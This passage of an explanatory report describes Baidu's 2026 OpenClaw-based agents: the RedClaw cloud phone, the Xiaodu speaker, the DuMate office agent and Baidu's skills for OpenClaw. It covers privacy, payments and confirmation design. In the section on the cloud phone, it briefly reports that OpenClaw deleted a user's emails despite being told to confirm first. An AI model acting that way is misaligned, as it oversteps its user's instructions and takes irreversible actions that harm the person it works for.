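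Users could ask RedClaw to order a meal or book a ticket as soon as they registered. Deep News gives these two examples but no list of supported apps or phones. The make of phone probably matters little because the apps run on Baidu's servers. The Red Finger service has versions for iPhones, Android phones and web browsers.

### How an agent uses a phone app

Some companies build an interface that lets other programs send their app structured requests, such as an order for one latte from a particular shop. An agent can use that interface, or it can look at the app's screen and tap the buttons as a person would. Using the interface is faster and less prone to error, but the app's owner has to allow it. Tapping works with most apps, although a redesigned page or a pop-up advertisement can cause the agent to make mistakes.

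RedClaw almost certainly operates apps by reading the screen and tapping. Deep News reports that RedClaw uses apps on a cloud phone and that users can watch every step, but does not describe the mechanism. An agent that only called APIs would not need a phone. Alibaba Cloud's similar product, MobileClaw, also runs on cloud phones and imitates how people use apps.

*X-OmniClaw Technical Report* (Ren, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) explains the technique in detail for an agent built at the phone maker OPPO. The agent first gets a structured list of the items on the screen, such as buttons and text boxes, from Android. This list can be incomplete, especially on pages full of advertisements, so the agent also uses text recognition and a model that locates items in a picture. The language model then checks whether the previous step worked and chooses the next one. The harness carries out the tap,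 and the cycle repeats with the new screen.

This can be slow. If ordering a meal takes 25 screens and the model needs four seconds for each, the order takes 100 seconds, which may be longer than the customer would take by hand. OPPO's agent saves time with deep links, addresses that open a particular page inside an app, so it can go straight to a search page without tapping through the menus.

The outlet All-Weather Technology tested RedClaw and found that it used two models, which Deep News lists as "qianfan" and "deepseek-v3.1-250821". DeepSeek-V3.1 accepts only text, so either RedClaw gives it a written description of the screen or the other model processes the screenshots. The name "qianfan" does not show which, because Baidu's Qianfan platform offers many models.

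### What the cloud phone protects

RedClaw runs on a separate cloud phone that Baidu gives each user, so it does not need permission to read anything on the user's own phone. As with DuClaw, this keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting files on the user's device. Baidu also encrypts the data from each task.

This was a useful selling point in China. According to Lawfare, the Doubao AI phone, which had an agent built into its operating system, had started a fierce debate a few months earlier about how much access such agents should have. RedClaw avoids part of that problem because it does not run on the handset itself.

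Ren and colleagues name RedFinger as an example of a cloud phone platform and point out that agents on such platforms cannot use the owner's real camera, sensors, settings or private files. The owner also has to maintain a separate identity in the cloud. To order dinner, for example, they would probably have to log in to the food app again on the cloud phone and enter their address, because the server does not have their location.

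Online accounts remain exposed once the owner has logged in, so a mistaken order from the cloud phone still costs real money. As its main protection, Baidu makes RedClaw pause at steps that involve private information or need authorisation until the user confirms or takes over.

This kind of pause is safer than telling the model to ask first. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it still deleted emails from her inbox faster than she could stop it. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, whereas the model cannot skip the pause if RedClaw's software enforces it. The software still has to recognise which steps are sensitive.

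Deep News doubts that seeing every step gives users real control. Someone who watches a long list of small actions may start approving them without understanding them. Fewer pauses would help, but each would have to come at the right moment. For a meal order, the most useful moment is probably just before payment, when the screen shows the restaurant, dishes, address and price together.

Running a separate cloud phone for every customer is also expensive. Deep News thinks Baidu would have to subsidise the service, limit its use or set tiered prices. It sees cloud phones as a temporary solution until handsets can run capable models safely.

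### RedClaw after March

RedClaw soon had competitors that used real phones. Kimi, Moonshot's AI assistant, has an app that installs OpenClaw on an Android phone. Its user guide recommends an idle phone so that the agent does not interfere with everyday use. Like RedClaw, this setup keeps the agent off the owner's main device, but it requires a spare phone instead of a cloud service.

On 29 June, OpenClaw released its own free apps for iPhone and Android. According to 智东西's *用手机“养龙虾”，OpenClaw首推独立App* (2026), the apps connect to the user's own Gateway. With permission, the agent can use the phone's contacts and calendar, and the user can approve or reject risky actions on the phone. Early users liked the smooth chat but reported crashes. The apps were mainly for controlling an agent on another machine, so they did not directly replace RedClaw's ability to tap through a food app.

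Baidu seems to have lost interest in the RedClaw name. It presented a new line-up of agents at its annual developer conference in May, and Simply Wall St's *Baidu Inc Introduces New Generation of AI Agent Products* (2026) lists DuMate, now with a mobile edition, along with a coding agent and other business products, but not RedClaw. The underlying cloud phone service continued, and 3DM lists an update to the Red Finger app on 30 August. It is unclear whether customers could still use the RedClaw agent by then.

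### How a spoken request reaches the lobster

According to 青山, Baidu claimed that the Xiaodu lobster was always available, that the whole family could use it, and that it could finish a task. People would not have to unlock a phone and open an app, and the agent could work across several apps and devices. Reuters reported that voice commands would trigger complex tasks across household devices.

Neither account explains how the speaker and OpenClaw work together, but the system probably follows the usual design of smart speakers. The speaker listens for its wake phrase, "Xiaodu Xiaodu", and sends the words that follow to Baidu's servers, where speech recognition turns them into text. Ordinary requests, such as playing a song, go to the regular voice assistant. In Baidu's demonstration, the employee told Xiaodu to "have the lobster" do the job, and those words probably sent the request to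 the agent.

From there, OpenClaw could treat the text like a message from a chat app. If someone asked when to leave for a seven o'clock train, the agent would have to identify the departure station, look up the journey time and allow for traffic. The model would then write a short answer, and Baidu's software would turn it into speech for the speaker to play.

A spoken answer suits this question because it is short and involves no purchase. It works less well for a choice between ten restaurants, which most people would rather see on a screen. Long tasks are also awkward, because if the agent finishes after twenty minutes, the speaker has to announce the result to whoever is in the room or send it to someone's phone.

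### The McDonald's coffee

In Baidu's demonstration, the user said, "Xiaodu Xiaodu, have the lobster order me a McDonald's coffee." The request leaves out nearly all the details needed to place the order, and 青山 does not explain how the agent filled them in.

| Step | What the agent needs to settle | What 青山 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Request | That the person wants a coffee from McDonald's | The lobster responded to the sentence |
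| App | Whether to use McDonald's own app or a delivery service | It opened "the relevant app", without a name |
| Shop | Which branch is open and close enough | Nothing |
| Item | Which coffee, what size, hot or iced | Nothing |
| Account | Whose login to use | Nothing |
| Address | Where to deliver, or whether to collect | Nothing |
| Payment | How to pay, and who approves it | Nothing |
| Confirmation | Whether the person accepts the order and its price | Nothing, though one spoken sentence was enough |
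| Result | Whether the coffee arrived | Nothing |

Baidu's staff could have prepared much of this in advance. With an account, address and usual drink already saved, the agent would have had few choices to make. People could reasonably set it up the same way at home, but this is an easier test than finding a suitable drink for someone who has never ordered before.

The wording also doesn't make clear whether the agent paid. 青山 uses *xiàdān*, which means placing an order, and Chinese shopping apps often create the order before asking the customer to pay. The agent may have stopped at an unpaid order, or someone may have approved the payment on a phone.

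It is also unclear whether the agent tapped through the app or used an official interface. McDonald's China's developer guide describes an interface for approved developers, who need separate permission for each function. 青山's description of the agent opening an app fits tapping somewhat better, but a reporter could also describe a request sent through an interface that way.

A later service from another coffee chain, Luckin Coffee, shows how some of the missing steps can work. On 9 June, Luckin released tools that let agents choose a shop, pick a drink and place an order. *我花7万token点了杯咖啡* (懒人, 2026) describes installing one of them by pasting a line of text into a terminal. Before ordering, the customer then logs in to Luckin through a web browser, which determines whose account the agent uses, and supplies a key for a language model.

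That coffee order used 70,000 tokens. If nearly all of them were new text for the model to read, they would cost about half a yuan at the Kimi K2.7-Code rates used earlier to price a DuClaw task. That is much less than the price of a coffee, but the setup would put off most people who just want to order one. A speaker could be much easier to use if Baidu handled the model and the customer linked their shopping account once.

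### One speaker, several people

A phone usually has one owner, who unlocks it and uses their own accounts, while a living-room speaker takes requests from adults, children and guests. If one parent has linked their account, an order from anyone else could be charged to that parent. The March reports contain no rule for who may order or who pays.

Voice recognition could help by matching a voice to a family member. It is convenient, but a cold or a noisy room can make the match less reliable, and a recording may fool it. Households could also set a spending limit, or let anyone put together an order and have the account holder approve it on their phone. Approval makes the speaker somewhat less convenient, but the account holder sees the full order before any money leaves the account.

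Payment companies already offer parts of this. A developer guide from Alipay (支付宝) describes how to connect its service to a robot dog from the mapping company Amap. The dog scans a payment code and its owner pays by voice, while Alipay's software on the owner's phone handles the payment and identity check. A speaker could use a similar link, but there is no evidence that Baidu used one for the coffee.

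Misheard words are another risk. In Mandarin, "four" (*sì*) and "ten" (*shí*) sound similar, especially in some regional accents, so a request for four burgers could become an order for ten. The model receives only the transcript and may not detect the mistake. The smart speaker could catch many such mistakes by reading back the item, quantity, address and total. Confirming every song or light switch would be tiresome, so it makes more sense to ask only before a purchase or another action that is hard to undo.

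Sharing the lobster could also compromise privacy within the family. If Baidu kept OpenClaw's default of one shared session for the smart speaker, one person's question about a birthday present or an illness could affect the answer given to the next person. Separate sessions would prevent this only if the system could identify who was speaking. Baidu may have changed the default, but its claim that the whole family could use the lobster doesn't show whether it did.

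### The September upgrade

By September, Baidu had replaced the lobster with a broader household agent. Xiaodu had announced a "family agent hub" strategy in July, and on 8 September it presented four new devices and an upgraded assistant that runs on DuMate. Caijing's *百度搭子全面接入小度硬件，百度智能体进驻家庭空间* (2026), a company announcement, traces the assistant to a 2025 product called Super Xiaodu and mentions neither OpenClaw nor the lobster. Some of OpenClaw's code may remain, but Baidu was no longer using the OpenClaw name to market its speakers.

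cola (2026), in *走出聊天框，Agent 开始进入现实世界*, explains that DuMate interprets the goal, plans the steps and uses the tools, while Xiaodu's software identifies family members and connects the devices. The new hardware lets the agent do more than it could through a speaker alone. One smart screen can find household appliances with its camera and control older ones by infrared, as an ordinary remote control does.

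A parent can manage the family schedule by sending a message, photo, voice recording or file to a WeChat bot linked to the household. They might write that a child has homework from six to eight, or that tomorrow's swimming lesson has moved from eight to seven. The system checks for conflicts, asks for confirmation, updates the screen at home and notifies the relevant family members. When the child records a poem for homework, the recording goes to the parent's WeChat.

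This partly answers the question about authority, because a request through a linked WeChat account comes from a known person, unless someone else has their phone. Written messages also don't need speech recognition. With a spoken request, the device still has to work out who is talking. Baidu also improved recognition for older people, with support for slow or unclear speech and 15 dialects. This should reduce mistakes, but expensive orders still need to be checked.

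The upgraded assistant can also watch a child through a camera. If a parent asks it to monitor homework, it looks for signs such as poor posture and distraction. It first gives the child a gentle reminder, then notifies the parent if the problem continues, and can place a WeChat call in an emergency. Xiaodu told cola that users had created more than 3,000 kinds of monitoring task, including checking whether a pet was going through the rubbish. That number shows varied demand but doesn't measure how accurately the cameras performed the tasks.

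Baidu also extended the assistant to shopping and travel. According to Caijing, family members can use one sentence to call a taxi, send someone on an errand, order takeaway food or look up tickets. This goes well beyond the coffee example from March, but Baidu still does not explain in the announcement whose account is charged, whether there is a spending limit or when the assistant asks for approval. It describes confirmation only for schedule conflicts.

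The cameras have similar gaps. cola argues that Xiaodu needs to show which data stays at home, what each family member may do, and who may see the results of a monitoring task. People also need to be able to stop or change a task at any time. These controls matter when the system reports on a child's habits and mood, because the child did not choose the camera and may not be able to turn it off.

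According to the announcement, Xiaodu reaches more than 55 million households, but that figure covers the whole brand. The family schedule features, for instance, were available on the new smart screen and large portable display, so older speakers may not have gained them. Baidu also faced more competition than in March. Google was bringing its Gemini assistant to speakers and cameras, Amazon was connecting Alexa+ to household devices and outside services, and on 2 September Tencent had shown nine devices that work with its WorkBuddy agent, including smart glasses and microphones.

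## DuMate, the agent for desktop computers

DuMate, the agent behind Xiaodu's September upgrade, began in March as a program for office work on a computer. Its Chinese name, Dazi, means a buddy for one shared activity, such as lunch or tennis. Baidu gradually built its other agents into DuMate or connected them to it. By July, DuMate had 6.74 million monthly active users on desktop computers, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Shifts AI Agent Dumate Toward Industry-Specific Workflows* (2026).

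### Files, data and forms

DuMate can sort and convert files, clean and join data, fill in forms, and produce Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. An agent can do much of this by writing short programs. To turn 200 Word files into PDFs, for example, the model can write a script for the harness to run. This saves tokens because the model doesn't have to read the files. Sorting invoices by supplier uses more tokens because the model has to read at least part of each one.

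Joining data means combining tables that describe the same things. Suppose one spreadsheet lists customers and their cities, another lists orders, and a manager wants sales by city. The agent can match the rows by customer number. If the tables contain only names, it has to decide whether "Hongda Beijing" and "Beijing Hongda Trading" are the same company. A strict match would leave out some orders, while a loose one could merge two customers. Either mistake gives a total that looks normal, so a careful agent lists the rows it could not match.

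DuMate fills in forms by copying details from one document into another document or a web page. In July, Baidu improved its ability to open web pages, click and follow links while the user watches, according to 雷峰网's *日均提问次数暴增 20 倍！百度搭子宣布重磅升级，企业版同步发布*. A mistake in a submitted purchase request may be harder to correct than one in a draft, so users should check the form before DuMate sends it.

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 tasks from DuMate users' sessions, and 159 of them involved at least two broad activities, such as coding and editing documents. The paper excluded the simplest sessions, so everyday use is probably less complicated. Coding came up in 89 tasks, more than document editing did.

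### From a request to finished slides

Suppose a sales manager has a folder with three monthly spreadsheets and asks DuMate for a ten-slide report on the quarter, including a comparison with two competitors' prices. The features 雷峰网 describes would cover most of this job. Baidu has not published the exact order of DuMate's steps, so the order below follows the way agents usually work.

DuMate first chooses whether to run the task in a sandbox in Baidu's cloud, in a sandbox on the manager's computer, or, for questions that need no tools, in a plain chat. It then reads the spreadsheets and writes a script to combine them. At this point it should check that the columns mean the same thing each month. If January's revenue includes tax and February's does not, every later chart will be wrong.

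DuMate opens the competitors' websites in a browser and collects their prices. It then drafts an outline with a main point for each slide. This is the best time for the manager to step in, because changing a line of the outline is much easier than rebuilding a finished slide. For some tasks, DuMate pauses after planning. In *AI办公，卡在哪了？*, 陈 (2026) asked for a short video, and the agent presented its plan as a table and waited for approval before generating anything.

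Next, DuMate picks a template, draws the charts, adds pictures and arranges everything on the slides. Baidu worked on all these steps for the July upgrade and promised results that users could edit. Being able to edit matters most for charts, because if a chart is only a picture, the manager cannot correct a number without asking DuMate to draw it again.

DuMate can still fail at the end of a job. Niu and colleagues describe a run in which it had to create 20 slides and an inspection report. It made the slides, then spent its remaining time checking whether any text overflowed by a few pixels, and reached the 30-minute limit before exporting the slides or the report. Saving a rough version before checking the layout would have given the user something to work with.

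If the run succeeds, the manager can continue on a phone, for example by asking for a shorter title while on the train. The phone and computer versions share a memory, so the manager would not have to explain the task again. Baidu also reported that the July upgrade cut average task time by 20 percent and improved "token utilisation" by 25 percent. It did not define token utilisation, but the improvement could mean that each job uses fewer tokens.

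### What stays on the computer

In May, Baidu described DuMate's design in 环球网's *百度搭子DuMate一天连登PinchBench与DeepResearch双榜首,成全球最能打的龙虾* (2026). For each task, the harness determines what the user wants and how sensitive the task is. It keeps private operations on the computer and sends complex reasoning to the cloud, so the user doesn't have to switch between them.

Some tasks are both private and complex, such as summarizing 30 performance reviews for a personnel manager. If DuMate sends the text to the cloud, the reviews are no longer private, but a model on the manager's laptop would probably write a worse summary. DuMate could remove the names before sending the reviews, although other details might still identify people. Baidu has not said which of these DuMate does, or whether it has a local model.

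It has not explained how the harness recognises sensitive material either. A folder called "Payroll" is easy to identify as sensitive, but a file called "notes" could contain passwords. Treating a private file as harmless is the more serious error, because its contents are sent to a server and the user cannot take them back. The opposite error may make the result slower or worse.

The harness also chooses what background information to give the model, based on the meaning of the task and the user's past behaviour. It might add last quarter's report when the manager asks for this quarter's, and leave out a conversation about train tickets. This gives the model less irrelevant text to process. But the harness could choose wrongly, leaving out an instruction that still applies or bringing back a template the client has since rejected.

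Shorter inputs should also save money. In the earlier DuClaw example of the electricity bill, the model read 188,000 tokens over eight requests because each one repeated 20,000 tokens of starting material. Cutting that material to 8,000 tokens would reduce the total to 92,000 and the input cost from 0.39 yuan to 0.20 yuan. However, the caching discount usually covers only text that repeats unchanged from the beginning of an earlier request. If the harness chose new background for every request, it could lose the discount altogether, and the shorter inputs would cost 0.60 yuan. Choosing the background once per task would avoid this. Baidu does not make clear which method DuMate uses.

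Baidu revises the harness and the skills using records of past runs. For example, if the records show that an expenses skill often confuses the day and the month, adding a line about date formats to the skill could fix the problem for everyone without retraining the model. Baidu has not said whether people or a model write the revisions, how it tests them, or whether users can exclude their own records.

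Those records can be detailed. Niu and colleagues, some of whom work at Baidu, had session records that included messages, tool use and file operations, and they reconstructed the files that users had uploaded. They anonymized the sessions and screened them for private information. Still, their work shows that Baidu keeps more than a count of requests for at least some sessions, and that it can collect the kind of record that Shen Dou predicted in March would improve agents.

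### How much of DuMate is OpenClaw

Baidu has called DuMate a full-strength OpenClaw for companies and presented it at an event about OpenClaw, but it has also called DuMate self-developed. 陈 applies that term to the harness, and 环球网 applies it to the skills in an article whose headline calls DuMate the world's most capable lobster. Both of Baidu's descriptions could be partly true if it started from OpenClaw's code and then replaced much of it.

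There is no public proof that DuMate and OpenClaw share code. OpenClaw's licence would let Baidu use the code without publishing its own version, but copies must include OpenClaw's copyright notice. Finding that notice among DuMate's installed files would therefore be good evidence of borrowing. Its absence would prove less, because any borrowed code could be running only on Baidu's servers.

DuMate came out less than two months after OpenClaw became popular at the end of January. That is a short time to build a new agent, so Baidu may have borrowed from OpenClaw. But Alibaba's DingTalk team had already started work on its agent in 2025, and Baidu may also have started early.

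By the summer, DuMate and OpenClaw were clearly different programs. Niu and colleagues tested DuMate 1.0.59 and a July version of OpenClaw as separate agents, each with its own way of deciding the next step. With the same model and tasks, DuMate used considerably more tokens than OpenClaw. These results are only weak evidence about the March version of DuMate, which Baidu had updated many times by then.

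The evidence for a shared skill format is somewhat better. OpenClaw's *creating skills* shows that its SKILL.md files start with a short header giving the skill's name and description. A project on GitHub manages skills across 11 Chinese agent products, including DuMate, Tencent's WorkBuddy and Zhipu's AutoClaw. Such a tool is easiest to build if the products use the same format, although it could also convert skills between formats.

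Even a shared skill format would not show that DuMate contains OpenClaw code, because developers can adopt a format independently. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of 11 coding agents and finds that nine support skills and that six, including OpenClaw, look for them in the same standard folder.

DuMate therefore shares OpenClaw's basic idea and probably its skill format, but it is unproven whether the two share code. The question matters for security because a flaw in OpenClaw's code would affect DuMate only if Baidu had copied that part, and customers can't easily check whether it did. By late 2026, DuMate was best understood as Baidu's own agent, which the company had first marketed as a "lobster".

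### From an early version to an enterprise edition

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| About 22 March | General release |
| 13–14 May | Mobile app, linked to the desktop version |
| June | iPhone version |
| 10 July | Enterprise edition, automatic choice of where tasks run, and a suite for online creators |
| August | Baidu begins merging its internal assistant dodo into DuMate |
| 27 August | 15 industry suites and 96 professional skills |
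| Early September | The coding tool Comate joins DuMate |
| September | Agent-building platform and a mobile app for the enterprise edition |

The first release was an "MVP" (minimum viable product), an early version with just enough features for people to use. In August, Shen counted 150 updates in five months, or about one a day. Frequent updates fix problems quickly, but they can also change how the agent handles a familiar request, which is a nuisance for a company that wants its monthly report prepared the same way every time.

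Baidu launched the mobile app at its developer conference in May. Unlike RedClaw's virtual phone, it let people reach their work on a computer. At the same conference, Baidu announced "OPC on DuMate", a support programme for one-person companies. 环球网's *Create2026百度AI开发者大会* (2026) describes help with everything from computing power to earning money from the finished product. Longgang's grants in March were also for one-person companies.

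The enterprise edition let a company decide which employees could use DuMate, how much computing each could use and which skills were available. Managers could review how the agent had carried out a task. The company could also keep employees' plans, data, skills and project results as shared assets. For example, if an accountant developed a good skill for checking travel claims, colleagues could keep using it after the accountant left.

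Shared assets also make it harder to change suppliers. A company could probably move its skills to another agent if both use the same format, but project histories and permissions would be harder to transfer. This could help Baidu keep customers, since businesses tend to try AI office software from several suppliers and compare the results (财新网, *百度智能体应用“百度搭子”主攻专业办公 发布15个行业套件*, 2026).

Baidu also needed other companies to sell and extend the product. On the day of the enterprise launch, it formed an alliance of sales, product and technical partners, including the telecoms company China Unicom and the television maker Skyworth. It published a standard for business skills so that outside software firms could add their own.

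### Suites for particular jobs

Li Jingqiu, DuMate's product architect, told 财新网 that AI products would struggle to stand out in ordinary Word, Excel and PowerPoint work. Li expected companies to compete on specialised jobs instead. By late August, DuMate's rivals included Tencent's WorkBuddy, ByteDance's Doubao Work and an office product from Alibaba's Qwen, according to 字母榜's *大厂混战AI办公，百度搭子靠什么抢占身位？* (2026).

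Baidu responded with suites, each of which combines knowledge of a field, a set of working steps and sources of data. The 15 suites of 27 August cover four areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finance | Corporate lending, financial analysis, budgets and forecasts |
| Business and law | Bid documents, purchasing, contract review |
| Products and research | User research, market analysis, software development |
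| Operations and personnel | Recruitment, training in company rules |

A contract review suite could list the clauses to look for, compare them with the company's usual terms and mark the differences. A good general agent might do the same if a lawyer explained the process, so the suite mainly saves the lawyer from having to explain it. Its value therefore depends on who wrote the steps. Li told 陈 that experienced investors had helped with the finance suite for individual users, and that popular bloggers and talent agencies had worked on the one for online creators.

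陈 tried the creators' suite, first asking for news in five fields. DuMate ran five searches at once, then searched again for missing details. 陈 chose a story about Nvidia buying Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models, and asked DuMate to turn it into a WeChat article. It produced a formatted page with alternative headlines, a summary and a cover picture of the right shape. For Xiaohongshu, a social app built around photos and short posts, it rewrote the story in a chattier style and made six matching vertical pictures.

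The video for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, took about 15 minutes to generate. DuMate divided the 60 seconds into four 15-second shots and spread 400 Chinese characters of narration across them. It was supposed to fit the script to normal speaking speed, but 400 characters a minute is fast compared with the roughly 300 that Mandarin newsreaders manage. The plan looked professional, but a human editor would probably have cut a quarter of the words.

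陈 also asked the finance suite to review recent movements in Hong Kong internet shares. DuMate gave a source and time for each figure and marked information it could not find as "not obtained". 陈 was impressed by both suites but does not report checking the figures or the facts in the WeChat article, so the test is better evidence of good formatting than of accuracy.

The creators' suite seems to have met a demand. Baidu said that about 2 percent of DuMate users wanted to create this kind of content before the launch, and 15 percent did four weeks after it. Some of the increase probably came from new users the suite attracted.

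### Bringing Baidu's other agents together

After Baidu began merging dodo into DuMate, it did the same with Comate, a commercial coding assistant. Comate had joined by 7 September and was to become one of DuMate's core modules, according to TMTPost's *百度文心快码并入百度搭子* (2026). Comate can read a large codebase, plan changes and work on several parts at once. A coding tool also helps office workers who never see the code, because an agent often needs a script to clean a spreadsheet or convert files.

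The mergers also meant Baidu no longer needed separate teams to build similar harnesses for office workers, programmers and its own employees. According to headlines from 财新网, its rivals were also consolidating, with Alibaba combining QoderWork, Wukong and a third agent, MuleRun, by early July, and ByteDance bringing teams together to create Doubao Work in August.

Baidu kept some specialist agents separate and linked them to DuMate. Miaoda builds apps from a description, Famou works on problems such as factory schedules and delivery routes, and Shengsuan analyses data from several sources. A user could ask DuMate for a sales dashboard, have Shengsuan prepare the figures and then adjust the finished app in Miaoda. Each handover saves the user from learning another product, but details of the request can get lost in the process.

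In September, Baidu added a platform for companies to build their own agents. 信報財經新聞's *百度搭子用戶按月增9倍 推企業版移動端和智能體開發平台* describes an interface that lets other software use the agents, along with settings for tools and skills. For example, a manufacturer could connect its stock records, purchasing rules and staff permissions, then build an agent that drafts an order when parts run low. Baidu also invited software and data companies to write connectors that let DuMate use their services.

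Shen said that businesses would need general, specialist and custom agents to work together, with DuMate connecting them to existing systems. This is a smaller version of his March idea that agents could become as basic as an operating system. It is more realistic because a company can give DuMate access to its own software, while Baidu cannot make Tencent or Alibaba open their consumer apps.

At an event on 21 September, Baidu set out plans for a global AI push centred on a product called Kooko. *Baidu’s Global AI Push Takes Shape in Kooko, Built Around Deliverables* (Lucia, 2026) emphasises finished work, which had also been DuMate's selling point in August. It is unclear whether Kooko runs on DuMate's harness.

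## The skills Baidu built for OpenClaw agents

Besides its own lobsters, Baidu released skills for any copy of OpenClaw. A skill is a folder of instructions that teaches an agent one kind of job. In March nobody knew whose lobster would succeed, but a company that supplied search, maps or app-building to all of them would have customers whichever one won.

The skills earn almost nothing. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all opened skill stores in March, but by June only ByteDance's Coze let people charge for a skill, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯、阿里、字节，混战Skill商店*. The other stores gave skills away, and their owners hoped to earn money from computing, model use, commissions or advertising. 钛媒体 describes the skills as bait to get people to use a company's model.

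If someone runs OpenClaw on a laptop with a Kimi model, Baidu sells neither the server nor the model, so it has to earn its money from the service behind the skill. Baidu also tries to get several skills onto each machine. One of them, ClawKit's *qianfan-clawhub*, only finds and installs other Baidu skills.

### How an agent searches Baidu

Suppose a user asks a lobster for this week's news about electric car subsidies in Shanghai. The model reads the instructions in the Baidu Search skill and runs a small program that comes with it. According to skills.sh's *baidu-search*, the model can specify the search words, the number of results (10 by default and 50 at most) and a time range, which here would be the past seven days. The program sends the request to Baidu with the user's access key, and Baidu returns a structured list of results. The model can then answer, open one of the pages or search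 again with different words.

The 4 March version also let an agent ask for videos or pictures, search only certain sites and block others, according to MyClaw's *baidu web search*.

A person who runs the same search on Baidu sees ads among the results, and advertisers pay when people click on them. An agent receives text instead of a page, and the skill's published instructions don't mention advertising. Baidu can instead charge for the search itself. ClawHub's security review of another skill that uses a Baidu key warns that searches may use up a quota or cost money.

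The user also pays for the tokens the model reads. If each result takes 200 tokens, ten results add 2,000 tokens and fifty add 10,000. At the Kimi K2.7-Code rate used earlier for DuClaw, this adds about 0.01 yuan to a search with ten results and 0.07 yuan to one with fifty. The money goes to the model's supplier, so a search on Baidu can bring in revenue for one of Baidu's competitors.

### What 45,000 downloads measure

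Shen Dou took his March figure of more than 45,000 downloads from ClawHub. Baidu called the search skill the world's most downloaded official skill from a search engine, according to China Electronics News. *Discover Better OpenClaw Skills*, an undated index of selected ClawHub skills, supports the claim for the skills it lists. It shows 45,200 downloads for Baidu's skill, so it probably dates from about the same week as Shen's figure. The skills for Exa, DuckDuckGo and Perplexity had between 11,000 and 17,000 each.

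The word "official" does a lot of work, because anyone can write a skill that uses somebody else's search engine. A month later, ClawSearch's *Most Downloaded AI Agent Skills* (2026) put Baidu's skill 15th among all skills and second among those for web search:

| Search skill | Downloads, 16 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Multi Search Engine | 115,962 |
| Baidu Search | 78,828 |
| prismfy-search | 76,503 |
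| openclaw-tavily-search | 52,760 |
| Brave Search | 50,541 |
| Tavily Search | 35,781 |

Baidu's total had grown by about 75 percent since the event. The ranking is only approximate. ClawSearch's *Top Skills by Category* (2026) gives exactly the same number for Brave Search three weeks later, which suggests some counts were out of date.

Download counts are also a poor measure of regular users, because one person may download a skill several times and many people try a skill once and forget it. MyClaw recorded 22,300 downloads of Baidu's skill but only 122 installations in total. The installation count must be too low, because the same page shows 128 copies currently installed. LLMBase's *Tavily 搜索 OpenClaw Skill* (2026) shows a similar gap for a Tavily skill, with 87,700 downloads and 1,300 installations. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, treat ClawHub downloads as a measure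 of attention and leave installation counts out of part of their analysis because they miss too many users. Baidu's skill therefore probably has between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of users.

Until mid-March, anyone could also inflate a skill's download count without limit. Silverfort, which describes the flaw in *Hijacking trust*, reported it on 16 March, the day before Baidu's event, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw to help Baidu.

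The reports of the event give only download figures. For Baidu's business, it would be more useful to know how many searches agents make and how many of those searches someone pays for. A thousand agents that each search fifty times a day are worth more to Baidu than 45,000 downloads by people who never search again.

### Miaoda App Builder

The skill for Miaoda, Baidu's app-building service, lets an agent have an app built for the user. One example from MeDo, the English-language version of Miaoda, is a restaurant booking tool.

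ClawHub's *Miaoda App Builder* sets out the procedure. The agent first sends Miaoda a description of the tool. Miaoda drafts a specification, and the agent can answer questions or add details, such as the number of tables and how long each booking lasts. Once the specification is ready, the agent tells Miaoda to generate the app, including the pages customers see, the program behind them and the database that stores the bookings. The agent then uses a final command to publish the app at a public web address.

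Later changes happen through the same conversation. If the owner wants to accept bookings for the terrace, the agent sends a message with two identification codes, one for the app and one for the conversation. If the agent left out the second code, Miaoda used to create a new app without warning, so an agent that had lost its notes could have left the restaurant with several half-finished booking systems. Baidu has since changed the skill's program to stop with an error when the code is missing.

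Baidu has a clearer way to earn money here than with search. Users need a Miaoda account and credits, and when they run out of credits they have to buy more, wait until the next day or invite new users. The finished app also runs on Miaoda's servers, so the restaurant stays a Baidu customer after the agent finishes. ClawHub advises users to make the agent ask before it generates or publishes anything, which protects their credits and privacy.

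Baidu called this the world's first OpenClaw skill for app development, which is hard to defend without a narrow definition. The index from about the time of the event already included appdeploy, a skill for putting web apps online with a database, which had 2,800 downloads. OpenClaw could also write the code for a simple app without a special skill. Baidu may have been the first to connect OpenClaw to a complete commercial app builder, but the index's one-line descriptions don't give enough detail to tell.

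By May, apps made with Miaoda had reached more than 10 million users, according to Baidu's figures in 环球网. The figure covers all Miaoda apps, most of which may be unrelated to the lobster agents.

### FaMou's search for better algorithms

FaMou, spelled Famou in some of Baidu's material, looks for better ways to solve problems that have a measurable result. For example, a delivery company with 40 vans probably already has a program that plans acceptable routes, and it could use FaMou to try to improve that program.

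According to the descriptions on skills.sh, one FaMou skill questions the user until the problem is clear and writes it down. It then prepares a starting program, an evaluator that scores each attempt, and instructions for the model. A separate skill submits the experiment, checks its progress and fetches the results. FaMou creates variations of the program, tests them with the evaluator and builds on the better ones. A search can involve many attempts, so the user needs a record of which version produced which score.

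Writing the evaluator is the hard part. If it measures only distance, FaMou may find a very short set of routes that keeps drivers at work for 14 hours. An agent can draft the evaluator, but somebody who knows the business has to check it. Baidu also promised that the skills would find the "global optimum", the best possible solution. A search like this normally returns the best solution it has tried, and for a problem as large as routing 40 vans there is usually no practical way to prove that nothing better exists.

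Baidu's best example is its report in May that FaMou had improved a measure in the control system of an automated container terminal by 10.21 percent. 环球网 doesn't say which measure, so the value of the improvement is unclear. A ten percent cut in waiting time for ships could be worth far more than a ten percent better score on an internal planning test.

Baidu's "world's first" claim is somewhat more plausible for FaMou's skills than for Miaoda's, but only if it refers to packaging the method as OpenClaw skills. Google DeepMind had presented AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms in much the same way, in May 2025. The index lists an earlier skill called self-evolve, but that one lets an agent change its own settings and instructions, which is a different job. Few people seem to have installed the FaMou skills through skills.sh, which shows a 1 beside each of the three, apparently the number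 of installations.

### Keyue's marketing skills

Keyue, the customer service and marketing business in Baidu's cloud division, released four marketing skills at the March event. They were part of what Baidu called China's first OpenClaw-based "digital employee" for company marketing. China Electronics News does not name the skills or describe what they do, so it is difficult to judge what was new about them.

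A car dealer might use such skills to follow up on enquiries. The agent could read the day's messages, pick out the people who asked for a test drive, draft a reply to each and give the sales staff a list of the most promising customers. The dealer would still want a person to check the prices and promises in the replies.

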